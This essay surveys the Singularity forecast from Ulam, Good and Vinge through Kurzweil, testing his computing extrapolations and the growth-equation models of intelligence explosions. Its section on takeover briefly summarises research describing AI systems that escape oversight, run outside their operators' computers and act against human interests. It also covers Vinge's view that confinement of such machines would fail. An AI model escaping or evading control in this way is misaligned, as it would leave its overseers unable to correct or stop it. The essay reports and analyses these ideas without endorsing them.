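# The Singularity as a forecast: from runaway machine intelligence to engineering the universe

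## What the Singularity prediction says

The Singularity is a predicted period in which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast for people to foresee. Writers have proposed versions of it since the 1950s. The best known comes from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who built early text- and speech-recognition systems and later joined Google. He goes much further than the others, predicting that the intelligence that follows the Singularity will leave Earth, spread through the cosmos and reorganise its matter and energy.

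The full prediction contains three claims, which people often discuss as one. The near claim is that machines will surpass people at intellectual work. The runaway claim is that those machines will then improve themselves faster and faster. The cosmic claim is that their successors will reorganise the universe.

### From a remark in the 1950s to Kurzweil's books

The word "singularity" came into the subject through an obituary of John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician and pioneer of electronic computing who died in 1957. In a long memoir, *John von Neumann 1903–1957* (1958), his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Ulam's paraphrase is a single sentence that does not mention thinking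 machines. It comes directly after von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in science.

In the 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one. Good said an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The term now means a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems improving AI.

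Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to the arrival of superhuman intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) remarked that von Neumann still seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, and made superhuman intelligence the essence of the event. It could come from a computer that "wakes up", a large network that wakes up along with its users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, or biological improvement of the brain. Minds better than ours would then drive progress, including progress in making minds. He chose the word because existing models of the world would fail at that point. He reported that science-fiction writers had already run into this problem. They could once set unknowable futures millions of years away, but now their careful extrapolations led to the unknowable soon.

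In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil based his prediction on the law of accelerating returns, his thesis that information technologies improve exponentially, by repeated multiplication, and that the rate of improvement itself rises. If this trend continues long enough, he argues, change will become so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life, and he calls this transformation the Singularity. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no defined value and near which its values can grow without limit, as with 1/x at x = 0. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil repeats that growth rates stay finite and that he uses the word as a metaphor for a change people cannot yet comprehend. He still expects the Singularity around 2045, when people will have merged with AI by extending their brains with virtual neurons in the cloud.

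### The six epochs

Kurzweil places the Singularity in a history of the universe that he divides into six epochs. Each epoch uses the information-processing methods of the previous one to create the next.

| Epoch | Kurzweil's name for it | Where the information sits |
|---|---|---|
| One | Physics and chemistry | Atomic structures |
| Two | Biology | DNA |
| Three | Brains | Neural patterns |
| Four | Technology | Hardware and software designs |
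| Five | Merger of technology and human intelligence | Human technology that has absorbed the methods of biology |
| Six | The universe wakes up | Matter and energy throughout the universe |

The Singularity begins with Epoch Five and spreads beyond Earth in Epoch Six. In 2024 Kurzweil wrote that humanity was still in the fourth epoch and that the fifth would begin when a machine passes a valid Turing test, meaning that a judge who converses with it by text cannot tell it from a person. So the first four rows summarize the past and the last two are predictions. The evolution of DNA and brains is no evidence that intelligence can cross the space between galaxies, but putting all six epochs in one sequence makes the predictions look like a continuation of the record.

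In Kurzweil's Epoch Six, intelligence first "saturates" the matter and energy near Earth, meaning that it uses them for computation as fully as physics allows, and then expands outward. In the 2024 book, ordinary matter turns into "computronium", matter organised for the densest possible computation.

Kurzweil makes the cosmic claim most boldly in the sixth chapter of his 2005 book, where he writes that such a civilization will "overcome gravity" and other cosmological forces and "engineer the universe it wants". He calls this the goal of the Singularity. In the same sentence he corrects himself, writing that "to be fully accurate, it will maneuver and control these forces", which makes the claim one about engineering rather than repealing physics. He had drawn the same distinction in *The Intelligent Universe* (Kurzweil, 2002), where he argued that intelligence will "trump cosmology" by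 manipulating natural laws. His example was a probe that destroys an asteroid on its way to Earth, which prevents the impact without changing how gravity works. On this reading, the open question is how much matter a civilization can move, and how far away.

### Why one claim does not carry the next

Kurzweil distinguishes three stages. In his questions and answers on *The Singularity Is Near*, he calls machines that match and then pass human intelligence "just the precursor". The Singularity itself comes when those machines redesign themselves too quickly for unenhanced people to follow. Expansion into the universe comes later, once civilization has used up the computing capacity of the solar system.

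Each step needs an additional premise. The runaway claim follows from the near claim only if every gain in machine ability produces further gains faster than the remaining improvements become harder to find. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, name four frictions that could prevent this. Research yields diminishing returns. Experiments need computing power and data, which may run short. Some tasks may be hard to automate, and some processes take time, such as training a large model for months. Because of these frictions, AI might advance no faster than it does now even if machines outperformed every human researcher.

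The gap between the runaway claim and the cosmic claim is wider. An AI system can test a change to its own software quickly, but it cannot speed up a factory or a star in the same way. Chan and colleagues note that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time. Those delays arise on a single planet, while the cosmic claim requires successors that can, and want to, rearrange matter across billions of light years.

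The idea also has an internal tension, because if models of the world fail at the Singularity, as Vinge said, nobody can predict what the minds that come after it will do with the universe. Kurzweil answers that people can reason about life after the Singularity just as physicists reason about the inside of a black hole without having been there. The comparison seems weak to the extent that physicists have a well-tested theory of gravity to reason from, while nobody has a tested theory of what superhuman minds would choose.

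The cosmic claim could also come true without the runaway claim, since a civilization could in principle spread slowly from star to star without an intelligence explosion. But Kurzweil's prediction needs all three claims, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose someone gives the near claim a 90 per cent chance, the runaway claim 50 per cent if the near claim is true, and the cosmic claim 10 per cent if both are. That person should give the whole prediction 4.5 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how someone can be nearly certain of the near claim and still dismiss the prediction as a whole.

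### What "takeover" means

Writers who predict that machines will take over have meant quite different things by it. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing said that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, at first expected people to hand all the problems of science and technology to machines and stop needing to work. He thought the outcome could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

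In 1965, Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge quoted this condition but did not believe the machine would be docile. He argued that it would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He expected confinement to fail and competition to defeat any ban, and he listed human extinction among the possible results. Kurzweil quoted the same passage but stopped just before the condition.

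The problem of control takes a different form for Kurzweil because he expects people and machines to become one civilization. In his forecast, people add nonbiological parts to their minds, and those parts keep growing while the biological part stays fixed, until nearly all of the civilization's intelligence is nonbiological. He insists that "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological", and in his 2024 book he denies that people are competing with AI.

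For people who decline to merge with machines, though, Kurzweil's forecast is closer to Vinge's than it sounds. Kurzweil writes that superhuman intelligences will seem like devoted servants to unenhanced people, and that serving them will take a trivial part of those intelligences' power. In both forecasts biological people lose control, but Kurzweil counts those who gain it as human.

Vinge did not rule out merging people with machines either. The best outcome he could hope for was that humans "would become their own successors", and he proposed research projects on joining people to computers. But he was less confident than Kurzweil. He pointed out that people have an evolved taste for deadly competition, so an enhanced person might be more dangerous than a machine built from nothing. He also wondered how much sympathy a mind that had grown for thousands of years could still feel for the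 person it had once been.

Takeover in current AI research usually means loss of control. Chan and colleagues describe AI systems that escape oversight, keep running outside their operators' computers and act against human interests, which in the extreme case could marginalize humanity or drive it extinct. They treat this as a risk that policy can reduce, whereas Vinge thought it was close to inevitable. They also warn of a takeover by people, in which a state or company uses AI to overwhelm every check on its power. In Epoch Six, by contrast, intelligence takes over matter.

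### Who holds which claim today

Prominent AI researchers now take the near and runaway claims seriously without adopting the cosmic one. The paper by Chan and colleagues has among its authors Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of the methods behind current AI, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They write that AI systems are on track to automate most AI research within a few years. They leave open whether an intelligence explosion would follow, and call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. Their examples of technologies that an explosion might bring forward are medical cures and atom-by-atom manufacturing, which fall far short of remaking galaxies.

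Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found similar views when they interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. All but two were comfortable discussing, or at least speculating about, an intelligence explosion as the natural consequence of such automation. They disagreed about when it would happen and how fast, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading companies. The interviews don't measure opinion across the field, because most of the 182 people invited did not take part, and many of those approached already worked on self-improving AI or had written about it.

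The participants used "singularity", "takeoff" and "intelligence explosion" almost interchangeably. One company scientist defended "singularity" as a good term, though people mock it, because the scientist could not see past the point where people build something that improves itself so quickly. Used this way, the word covers only the runaway claim. Using it this way does not mean rejecting the cosmic claim, which a researcher worried about the next five years does not need to settle.

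### Forecasts, scenarios and speculation

Different kinds of predictions about the Singularity need different tests. A forecast is a claim with a date and a probability, such as a 70 per cent chance of rain tomorrow, which can be scored against what happens. Kurzweil's claim that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029 is close to a forecast. It has a date, and his bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor gives it written rules, but it has no stated probability.

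A scenario describes one possible course of events in detail. A well-known example is *AI 2027*, an account of near-future AI development by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. Readers can ask whether each step in a scenario follows plausibly from the last, and a scenario can be useful even if events turn out differently.

Speculation is a claim that has no agreed method of scoring, though it may still be true. Kurzweil uses the word for his hunch that civilization will find a way around the speed of light. A claim can also stop being speculation over time. Good put "speculations" in the title of his 1965 paper, and researchers now try to measure whether the feedback he described is strong enough to accelerate.

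### Reading the large numbers

Kurzweil argues for all of this with very large numbers, written as powers of ten. The exponent, the small raised figure, is the number of zeros after the 1, so 10³ is 1,000 and 10⁶ is a million. A negative exponent gives a fraction, so 10⁻³ is one thousandth. Raising the exponent by one makes the number ten times as large. Multiplying two powers of ten means adding their exponents, and dividing means subtracting them.

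Kurzweil counts operations per second, the number of elementary computing steps a system performs each second, and abbreviates them as "cps", for calculations per second. He estimates a functional equivalent of one human brain at 10¹⁶ cps and all human brains together at 10²⁶ cps, which equals the total for ten billion brains (10¹⁰ × 10¹⁶). These are estimates of raw speed, and Kurzweil grants that computing capacity enables intelligence but is not the only thing that determines it.

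The fastest supercomputers of 2005 ran at about 10¹⁴ operations per second, a hundredth of Kurzweil's figure for a single human brain. For a computer made of the whole universe, he gives 10⁹⁰ operations per second, which is 10⁶⁴ times the capacity of all human brains combined.

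## How Kurzweil projects computing growth to the whole universe

Kurzweil gets from present-day computers to 10⁹⁰ operations per second by extending a growth trend. He published a simple version of the calculation in his 2002 talk and a more elaborate one in his 2005 book. Both assume that computing will keep growing for another two or three centuries at least as fast as it did in the late twentieth century. He expects this because of the law of accelerating returns.

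### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil attributes the acceleration to feedback. As in his six epochs, each stage supplies the tools for the next, which then goes faster. His main example is computers. He recalls that engineers designed the first ones with pencil and paper, whereas by 2002 a designer set some high-level parameters and software worked out twelve levels of detail. Spending creates a second feedback. As computing gets cheaper and more useful, people spend more on it, including on the research that improves it.

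The best-known trend of this kind is Moore's law, the observation by Gordon Moore of Intel that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil treats it as part of a longer trend. He plotted 49 famous calculating machines of the twentieth century by their price-performance, the computing speed that a fixed sum buys. Price-performance kept growing through five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Each followed an S-curve, with a slow start, a steep rise and a levelling off. Vacuum tubes, for instance, shrank until they could no longer hold a vacuum. By then transistors already had a market in portable radios, and they replaced the tubes.

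Kurzweil also found that growth was speeding up. Price-performance took three years to double at the start of the century, two years in the middle and about one year at the end. He calls this growth doubly exponential because the doubling time shrinks, whereas in ordinary exponential growth it stays the same.

In an appendix to the 2005 book, Kurzweil derives both exponential and doubly exponential growth from a small model. Let V be computing power per unit of cost and W the stock of knowledge about building computers. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge (V = c₁W) and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to power (dW/dt = c₂V). Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is ordinary exponential growth. He then adds N, the resources people devote to computing, and assumes N also grows exponentially. Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to N × V, so W grows doubly exponentially.

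So in this model the second exponential comes entirely from rising spending. By Kurzweil's figures, information technology grew from 4.2 per cent of gross domestic product in 1977 to 8.2 per cent in 1998. Its share can rise only about twelvefold more before it makes up the whole economy, and after that spending on computing can grow no faster than the economy.

Kurzweil also considered steeper equations. If knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its own square, for example, it reaches infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. He rejected these equations because matter and energy seem to be finite and because the double exponential matched his data.

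### The calculation of 2002

In his talk, Kurzweil says that computing capacity grows at least a thousandfold every decade, which amounts to doubling every year. Over thirty decades, that means growth by a factor of (10³)³⁰, or 10⁹⁰. He compares this with the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the particles of the universe represent about 10⁹⁰ bits of information, and concludes that intelligence could saturate the universe within 300 years. He calls the projection conservative because the growth rate is rising.

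One of the two numbers is a growth factor and the other is an amount of information, so comparing them requires a starting level. Elsewhere in the talk, Kurzweil puts the machines of 2002 millions of times below the 10²⁶ operations per second of all human brains, which implies roughly 10²⁰. Multiplying that by 10⁹⁰ gives 10¹¹⁰, far above his 10⁹⁰ for the whole universe. Growth by a factor of 10⁷⁰ would have been enough, which takes about 233 years at a thousandfold a decade.

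The slip therefore weakens his own case, since his premises allow an earlier date. The premises are the weaker part of his argument. He assumes that growth will hold steady for 300 years and conjectures that civilization will get around the speed of light.

### The calculation of 2005

The book replaces the round thousandfold with a curve fitted to the machines of the twentieth century.

| Date | Operations per second | What the figure rests on |
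|---|---|---|
| Start of the twentieth century | 10⁻⁵ for $1,000 | Estimates for mechanical calculators |
| End of the twentieth century | 10⁸ for $1,000 | Speeds and prices of real computers |
| 2100 | 10⁶⁰ for $1,000 | The fitted curve, extended by a century |
| 2100 | 10⁶⁹ for $1 trillion | The same curve and an assumed budget |
| Before 2200 | 10⁹⁰ in total | The same curve, and a way round the speed of light |

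With S as the operations per second that $1,000 buys, the fitted curve is

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.

This gives an exponent of −5 for 1900, as in the table, and about 58 for 2100, which Kurzweil rounds to 60. By 2100, price-performance would be doubling roughly every four months.

Most of the growth to 10⁶⁰ operations per second for $1,000 is extrapolation. Price-performance rose by 13 powers of ten in the twentieth century, and Kurzweil's curve has it rising by 52 in the twenty-first. If it kept doubling every year, $1,000 would buy 10³⁸ operations per second in 2100. The other 22 powers of ten come from the assumption that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

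The trillion dollars is a modest assumption by comparison, since Kurzweil believed the world already spent about that much on computing each year. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so it multiplies the figure by 10⁹, to 10⁶⁹.

So far the calculation needs only the matter in the solar system, whose capacity Kurzweil puts at between 10⁷⁰ and 10⁸⁰ operations per second. His curve reaches that range early in the twenty-second century. Further growth requires matter from other stars and galaxies, so the time it takes depends on how far away they are. The formula can't account for distance because its only input is the year. Kurzweil therefore says that civilization will saturate the universe before 2200 only if it finds a way around the speed of light, and that otherwise it will take "billions of years, not hundreds". Without the conjecture that it will find one, the curve can support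 a date for the solar system at most.

### Computing growth since 2005

Judging by figures Kurzweil gave in 2024, computing per dollar grew more slowly after the book came out than the fitted curve predicted. He reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing, after inflation, as it had in 2005. That is between 13 and 14 doublings, or one about every sixteen months. The curve implies growth of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023, some twenty times what he reported, with the doubling time falling from almost fourteen months to eleven.

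Growth was therefore exponential and very fast. It may have accelerated a little, but not as quickly as Kurzweil predicted. In the same book he says that a dollar buys 1.6 trillion times as much computing as in 1959, which implies a doubling about every twenty months before 2005 and every sixteen months since. His charts use a logarithmic scale, where each step up multiplies the value by ten, so ordinary exponential growth makes a straight line and doubly exponential growth bends upward. The 2005 chart begins around 1900 and bends upward, while the 2024 chart begins in 1939 and shows what Kurzweil calls a "roughly straight line". Much of the earlier bend seems to have come from slow growth in the decades of mechanical calculators.

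If price-performance starts from 10⁸ in 2000 and doubles every sixteen months, a trillion dollars buys about 10⁴⁰ operations per second in 2100, which is 29 powers of ten below Kurzweil's figure. The same rate still reaches 10⁹⁰ in about 2320, little more than a century after his date. Any steady exponential reaches any finite number fairly soon, so a curve that reaches 10⁹⁰ is not evidence that such a computer is physically possible.

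The result also depends on what one measures. Kurzweil reported in 2005 that the number of transistors in Intel's processors doubled every two years, processor performance every 1.8 years, and the memory that a dollar buys every 1.5 years. The cost of each transistor switching operation halved every 1.1 years. His claim of yearly doubling is at the fast end of this range. When he compared the multimillion-dollar IBM computer he had used as a student in 1967 with his $2,000 machine of 2004, he got a doubling every 18.5 months, though he argued that counting memory and other improvements would shorten the doubling time.

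The 1.1-year figure was so low partly because transistors were switching faster as well as getting cheaper, but the speed gains soon largely stopped. The economist John Quiggin (2012) republished his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book in *Singularity review repost*, and a reader replied that Intel's chips had reached about 3 gigahertz around 2002 and had hardly got faster in the ten years since. Manufacturers were putting more processors on each chip instead. This slowdown probably explains part of the gap between Kurzweil's curve and what happened.

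Quiggin thought Moore's law was the only part of Kurzweil's case worth taking seriously. He assumed that computing power doubles every two years, so it takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold, rather than the ten years Kurzweil assumes. Over the 300 years of the 2002 calculation, Quiggin's rate produces growth by a factor of 10⁴⁵.

### Cheaper computing and more computing

Total computing capacity differs from price-performance because it also grows when people buy more machines. In Kurzweil's figures for memory chips, the cost of a bit halved every 1.5 years, but the number of bits that manufacturers shipped doubled every 1.1 years because customers were spending more.

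Rising spending can make the trend look faster than the technology is improving. Kurzweil reports that companies worldwide invested $189 billion in AI in 2022, thirteen times as much as a decade earlier. If price-performance doubles every sixteen months, computing becomes about 180 times cheaper over a decade. If spending on machines also rose thirteenfold, total capacity would grow more than 2,000-fold. That exceeds the thousandfold figure in the 2002 talk, though price-performance alone falls well short of it. But spending cannot keep growing at this rate, because two more decades of it would raise annual investment from $189 billion to about $32 trillion, roughly a third of world output in 2022.

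Quiggin argues that whether spending on computing rises as it gets cheaper depends on the elasticity of demand, which compares how much more people buy with how much the price has fallen. If the elasticity is above one, computing takes a growing share of the economy, and fast growth spreads to whatever computers take over. If it is below one, computers do much the same things as before at almost no cost, and the rest of the economy carries on as usual. Quiggin judged the elasticity to be slightly above one.

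He also suggested why demand might stay near that level. In weather forecasting, steady improvements in accuracy require exponential increases in computing. If most problems eventually follow this pattern, growth in operations per second will greatly overstate growth in what the machines can do. This matters for Epoch Six because Kurzweil describes the universe's 10⁹⁰ operations per second as an amount of intelligence.

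### When the curve levels off

Theodore Modis, a physicist who has spent much of his career fitting S-curves to data, is the most persistent critic of Kurzweil's curve. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), Modis holds that anything that grows under competition meets a natural limit. He thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of an S-curve for an endless exponential.

Data on past growth cannot easily show whether growth will level off. In the standard S-curve, the growth rate at size x is k(1 − x/K), where k is the unrestricted rate and K is the ceiling. At 1 per cent of the ceiling, growth still runs at 99 per cent of the unrestricted rate, so a technology that will stop at a hundred times its present level looks almost the same as one that will never stop.

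Kurzweil agrees that each technology levels off, but argues that when one stalls, research money and interest shift to the next, so a series of S-curves adds up to continuing exponential growth. According to Fisher and Severini, he told Modis that the two of them disagree only about how long the levelling off will take. That seems right, because Kurzweil also expects the growth of computing to reach a limit in the twenty-second century, when it runs out of matter and energy to use.

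The record partly supports his answer. Computing has moved to a new technology four times, and people who predicted the end of Moore's law have repeatedly had to postpone it. Quiggin noted in 2005 that chip makers had plans for only two or three more generations, but added that, according to Moore, they had never planned further ahead than that.

However, the next change of technology is late. In 2002 Kurzweil expected computing to move to three-dimensional circuits built from molecules in ten or fifteen years. In the 2005 book he expected this sixth technology to take over when Moore's law ran out, before 2020. In 2024 he still described the replacement of transistors as a future event. The growth since 2005 shows that transistor chips had more room for improvement than many people thought. The projection to 10⁹⁰ depends on a new technology arriving each time an old one reaches its limits,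 which the growth since 2005 does not test.

Modis's method has had its own failures. In the early 2000s he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72 per cent of the population, though he presented that number as notional. Fisher and Severini point out that the figure for the United States is now about 92 per cent and still rising. They argue that an S-curve suits a quantity with a built-in maximum, such as a percentage, but that anyone who applies one to the whole history of technology is assuming the limit they are trying to find.

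They also describe a much earlier exponential forecast by the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904 he based a "Law of Acceleration" on the doubling rate of coal extraction, and he later extended the law to human thought. He predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams also started from a real trend, but he mistakenly treated it as a law of history.

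### The milestone charts

Kurzweil uses another set of charts as evidence that acceleration is a law that extends beyond a single century of computing. They plot the major events of biological and human history, from the origin of life to the internet, with the time to the next event on one axis and the number of years ago on the other, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall near a straight line, which means that major events have come at ever shorter intervals.

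The obvious objection is that somebody had to choose the events. People know far more about recent history than about the remote past, so a list that includes both the first cells and the printing press will contain more recent events whatever the true pace of change. Kurzweil replies that the line does not depend on his own choices, because he found the same acceleration when he combined fifteen lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. Modis had merged 203 events from similar lists into 28 clusters, which also show the acceleration.

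Combining lists reduces only the errors that differ between lists. If all the compilers remember the recent past better, the average keeps that bias. Kurzweil mentions in his notes that three of the lists cover only the evolution of humans and their relatives, so those lists could add events only near the present. Some of the slope also comes from the choice of axes. The gap after an event cannot be longer than the time since that event, so an event from a thousand years ago cannot be followed by a gap of a million years.

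Modis, who supplied much of this data, draws the opposite conclusion, that it follows an S-curve and is now near the middle. The systems theorist Graeme Snooks accuses Kurzweil of unscientific historicism, meaning that he reads laws into history that his models cannot support. Fisher and Severini contrast Kurzweil's certainty with the position of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who treats continued growth as a condition that will probably hold but that nobody can guarantee.

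The computing trend survives these objections because it rests on the prices and speeds of actual machines. Kurzweil uses the milestone charts to argue that computing belongs to a process billions of years old, which would be a reason to expect a new technology whenever an old one reaches its limits. If the charts mostly reflect how people write history, they don't support that expectation, and the projection to 10⁹⁰ extends little more than a century of data by two or three centuries.

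## Whether AI that improves AI produces runaway growth

In Kurzweil's account of accelerating returns, better computers help people design still better ones. In the stronger claim of runaway growth, machines take over the designing. Philosophers first argued for this claim from a few premises, and economists later turned the argument into an equation that researchers can partly test with data from AI companies.

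### The argument from better designers

I. J. Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. His argument relies on the unstated assumption that if people can design the first such machine, a better designer can improve on it, and each successor can improve on the last.

"Unquestionably" seems too strong, because the premises allow the improvements to shrink. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, and each later improvement is half the size of the one before. The improvements never stop, but no machine is more than about 21 per cent better than the first. An explosion also requires the improvements to stay large and come quickly.

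The philosopher David Chalmers tried to fill part of this gap in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He writes AI for a machine at least as intelligent as a person and AI+ for one more intelligent than any person. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs as follows:

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
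3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.
4. So there will be AI++.

Chalmers adds that each premise holds only "absent defeaters", such as disasters, a lack of interest in building these machines, or active efforts to prevent them. The third premise contains Good's explosion. Chalmers supports it with a proportionality thesis, that more intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine can design one 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, 73 generations produce a thousandfold increase. That takes about six years at one generation a month and 146 years at one every two years, so the thesis alone is not enough to determine whether the growth would be explosive.

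It also has to hold for all 73 generations. Chalmers doubts that returns would diminish, because fairly small differences in ability among people seem to produce large differences in what they design. He compares Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person. But Turing worked when the field was new, so his example is weak evidence of what equal talent would achieve after the easier discoveries had been made.

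### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he disputes the assumption that their intelligence would keep growing rapidly. Most supporters of the hypothesis expect machines to become several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, which would require rapid growth to last a long time. Thorstad thinks a claim of such prolonged growth starts out improbable and needs strong evidence, which its supporters have not given.

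He also argues that good ideas get harder to find as more of them are discovered. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. The productivity of semiconductor research also fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up Moore's law only by using far more labour and capital.

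Falling research productivity is compatible with runaway growth, provided that it falls slowly enough, so the chip figures are weaker evidence against the runaway claim than they appear. At one doubling every two years, chip capacity doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or just over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore accompanied about five doublings of capacity. If the chips themselves had supplied the research effort, it would have grown much faster than the problems got harder. In reality, people and factories supplied it, and they don't double when chip capacity does.

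Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, argue that AI workers can multiply much faster than human ones, which could restore to the whole economy the increasing returns that diminishing research productivity takes away. The Foundation for American Innovation, in *The limits to explosive growth*, replies that their result depends on very large assumptions, including that knowledge spillovers fully offset the diminishing returns to other inputs.

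Thorstad objects that bottlenecks would limit growth, because a process can go no faster than its slowest essential part allows. If AI did 90 per cent of research work instantly and people did the rest at their present speed, research would go only ten times faster, however good the AI became. Supporters of the forecast reply that AI would also take over the remaining tasks, or find ways to do research that rely less on them. How well this reply works depends on which tasks are hard to automate, and there is very little data on that.

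It is also unclear what "intelligence" measures. Thorstad considers the claim that machines have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. The figure comes from 25 doublings, one every two years, and describes hardware much better than intelligence in any ordinary sense. He asks for a definition of intelligence that makes such a claim true and still supports the conclusions people draw from it. Recent economic models avoid the problem by measuring the quality of AI software instead, though this has drawbacks.

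### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation. With A for software quality and E for the amount of research labour, it is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

The exponent λ describes how strongly progress responds to labour. At λ = 1, doubling the labour doubles the progress. The exponent β describes how fast ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

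Now suppose AI does all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = cA^(1+e), where e = λ − β and c is a constant.

The percentage growth rate is then cA^e. When e is zero, the rate stays constant and growth is exponential. When e is negative, growth slows because ideas get harder to find faster than extra labour can compensate. When e is positive, every improvement raises the growth rate, so each doubling takes only 2^(−e) times as long as the last.

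These ever-shorter doublings take a finite total time, just as 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2. As A grows, A^(−e) shrinks, and under this equation it falls at a constant rate of ec. It therefore reaches zero, and A reaches infinity, after a time of 1/(ecA₀^e), where A₀ is the starting level.

The returns to research effort, r = λ/β, express the same condition as a ratio. Since e = β(r − 1), growth accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when r is below 1.

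*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) works through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, values taken from Chan and colleagues. These give e = 0.39 and r of about 1.39. In the example, the software starts at a growth rate of 0.154 a month, which would double it every 4.5 months if the rate stayed constant. A then reaches infinity after 1/(0.39 × 0.154) months, or about 16.7 months. Because growth speeds up from the start, the first doubling takes only 3.9 months. If the first doubling instead takes 4.5 months, A reaches infinity after 19 months.

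Chan and colleagues reach a similar number, about 17 months, but theirs is the time until progress is ten times as fast as today. By then A has doubled eight or nine times. In the 19-month version, the equation puts the remaining, infinite growth in the last two months.

The model fails at that point. Li and colleagues present the date as an illustration, and Chan and colleagues note that some problems must be solved in sequence and that hardware speed is limited. Economists have tested such equations against growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in an explosion. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted a similar curve to two thousand years of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth slowed long before that date.

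Another weak point in the example is that λ is above 1. Economists usually assume that it is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, e would be −0.01 and growth would not accelerate. If λ were 1 and r stayed at 1.39, growth would still explode, but after about 23 months.

### Fast growth that stays finite

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that growth towards infinity is harder to get than these models suggest. (He uses r for the exponent of A, which is 1 + e here. The threshold is 1 in both notations.)

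Part of his argument is that if progress is proportional to A × log A instead of a power of A, growth is doubly exponential, as in Kurzweil's model. A then eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential but remains finite at every date.

Ord's more important point is that the equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI improves in rounds, since a new system has to exist before it can help build the next one. He calls the length of a round the generation time. If every round takes three months, only four fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so A cannot reach infinity by any date, however much the gains grow from round to round. Li and colleagues find the same when they add a fixed delay to their model.

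Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds of improvement shrink towards zero quickly enough. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined machines that do the research behind Moore's law. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The machines then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and infinitely many fit into four years. When rounds shrink like this, growth reaches infinity even if each round adds only the same amount.

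In practice, rounds of self-improvement probably have a minimum length. According to Ord, a new method of printing chips takes decades and a better training process takes months. An AI system can redesign its software tools in seconds, but those tools account for only a small part of its capability. He therefore finds it plausible that progress will accelerate while AI shortens the rounds, continue at a faster exponential rate once they can't get any shorter, and eventually level off. Even if a system's monthly growth rate rose from 10 to 20 and then 30 per cent, that would not show that its growth was heading towards infinity.

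However, the runaway claim requires only that improvement accelerate, not that it become infinite, and Ord's trajectory includes a period of acceleration. It remains uncertain how long that period lasts and how much the systems improve during it. Ord also warns that even a steady tenfold speed-up, which would fit a decade of progress into each year, could be dangerous.

### What the models count as progress

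A model in which A stands for efficiency describes a growing number of researchers who need not be any cleverer. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and says that a model of an actual intelligence explosion is still missing. Chan and colleagues suggest that no number of mediocre researchers may be able to replace one genius. If so, models that count researchers understate the effect of more capable AI. But a huge gain in efficiency might not help with tasks where nobody can easily tell a good answer from a bad one.

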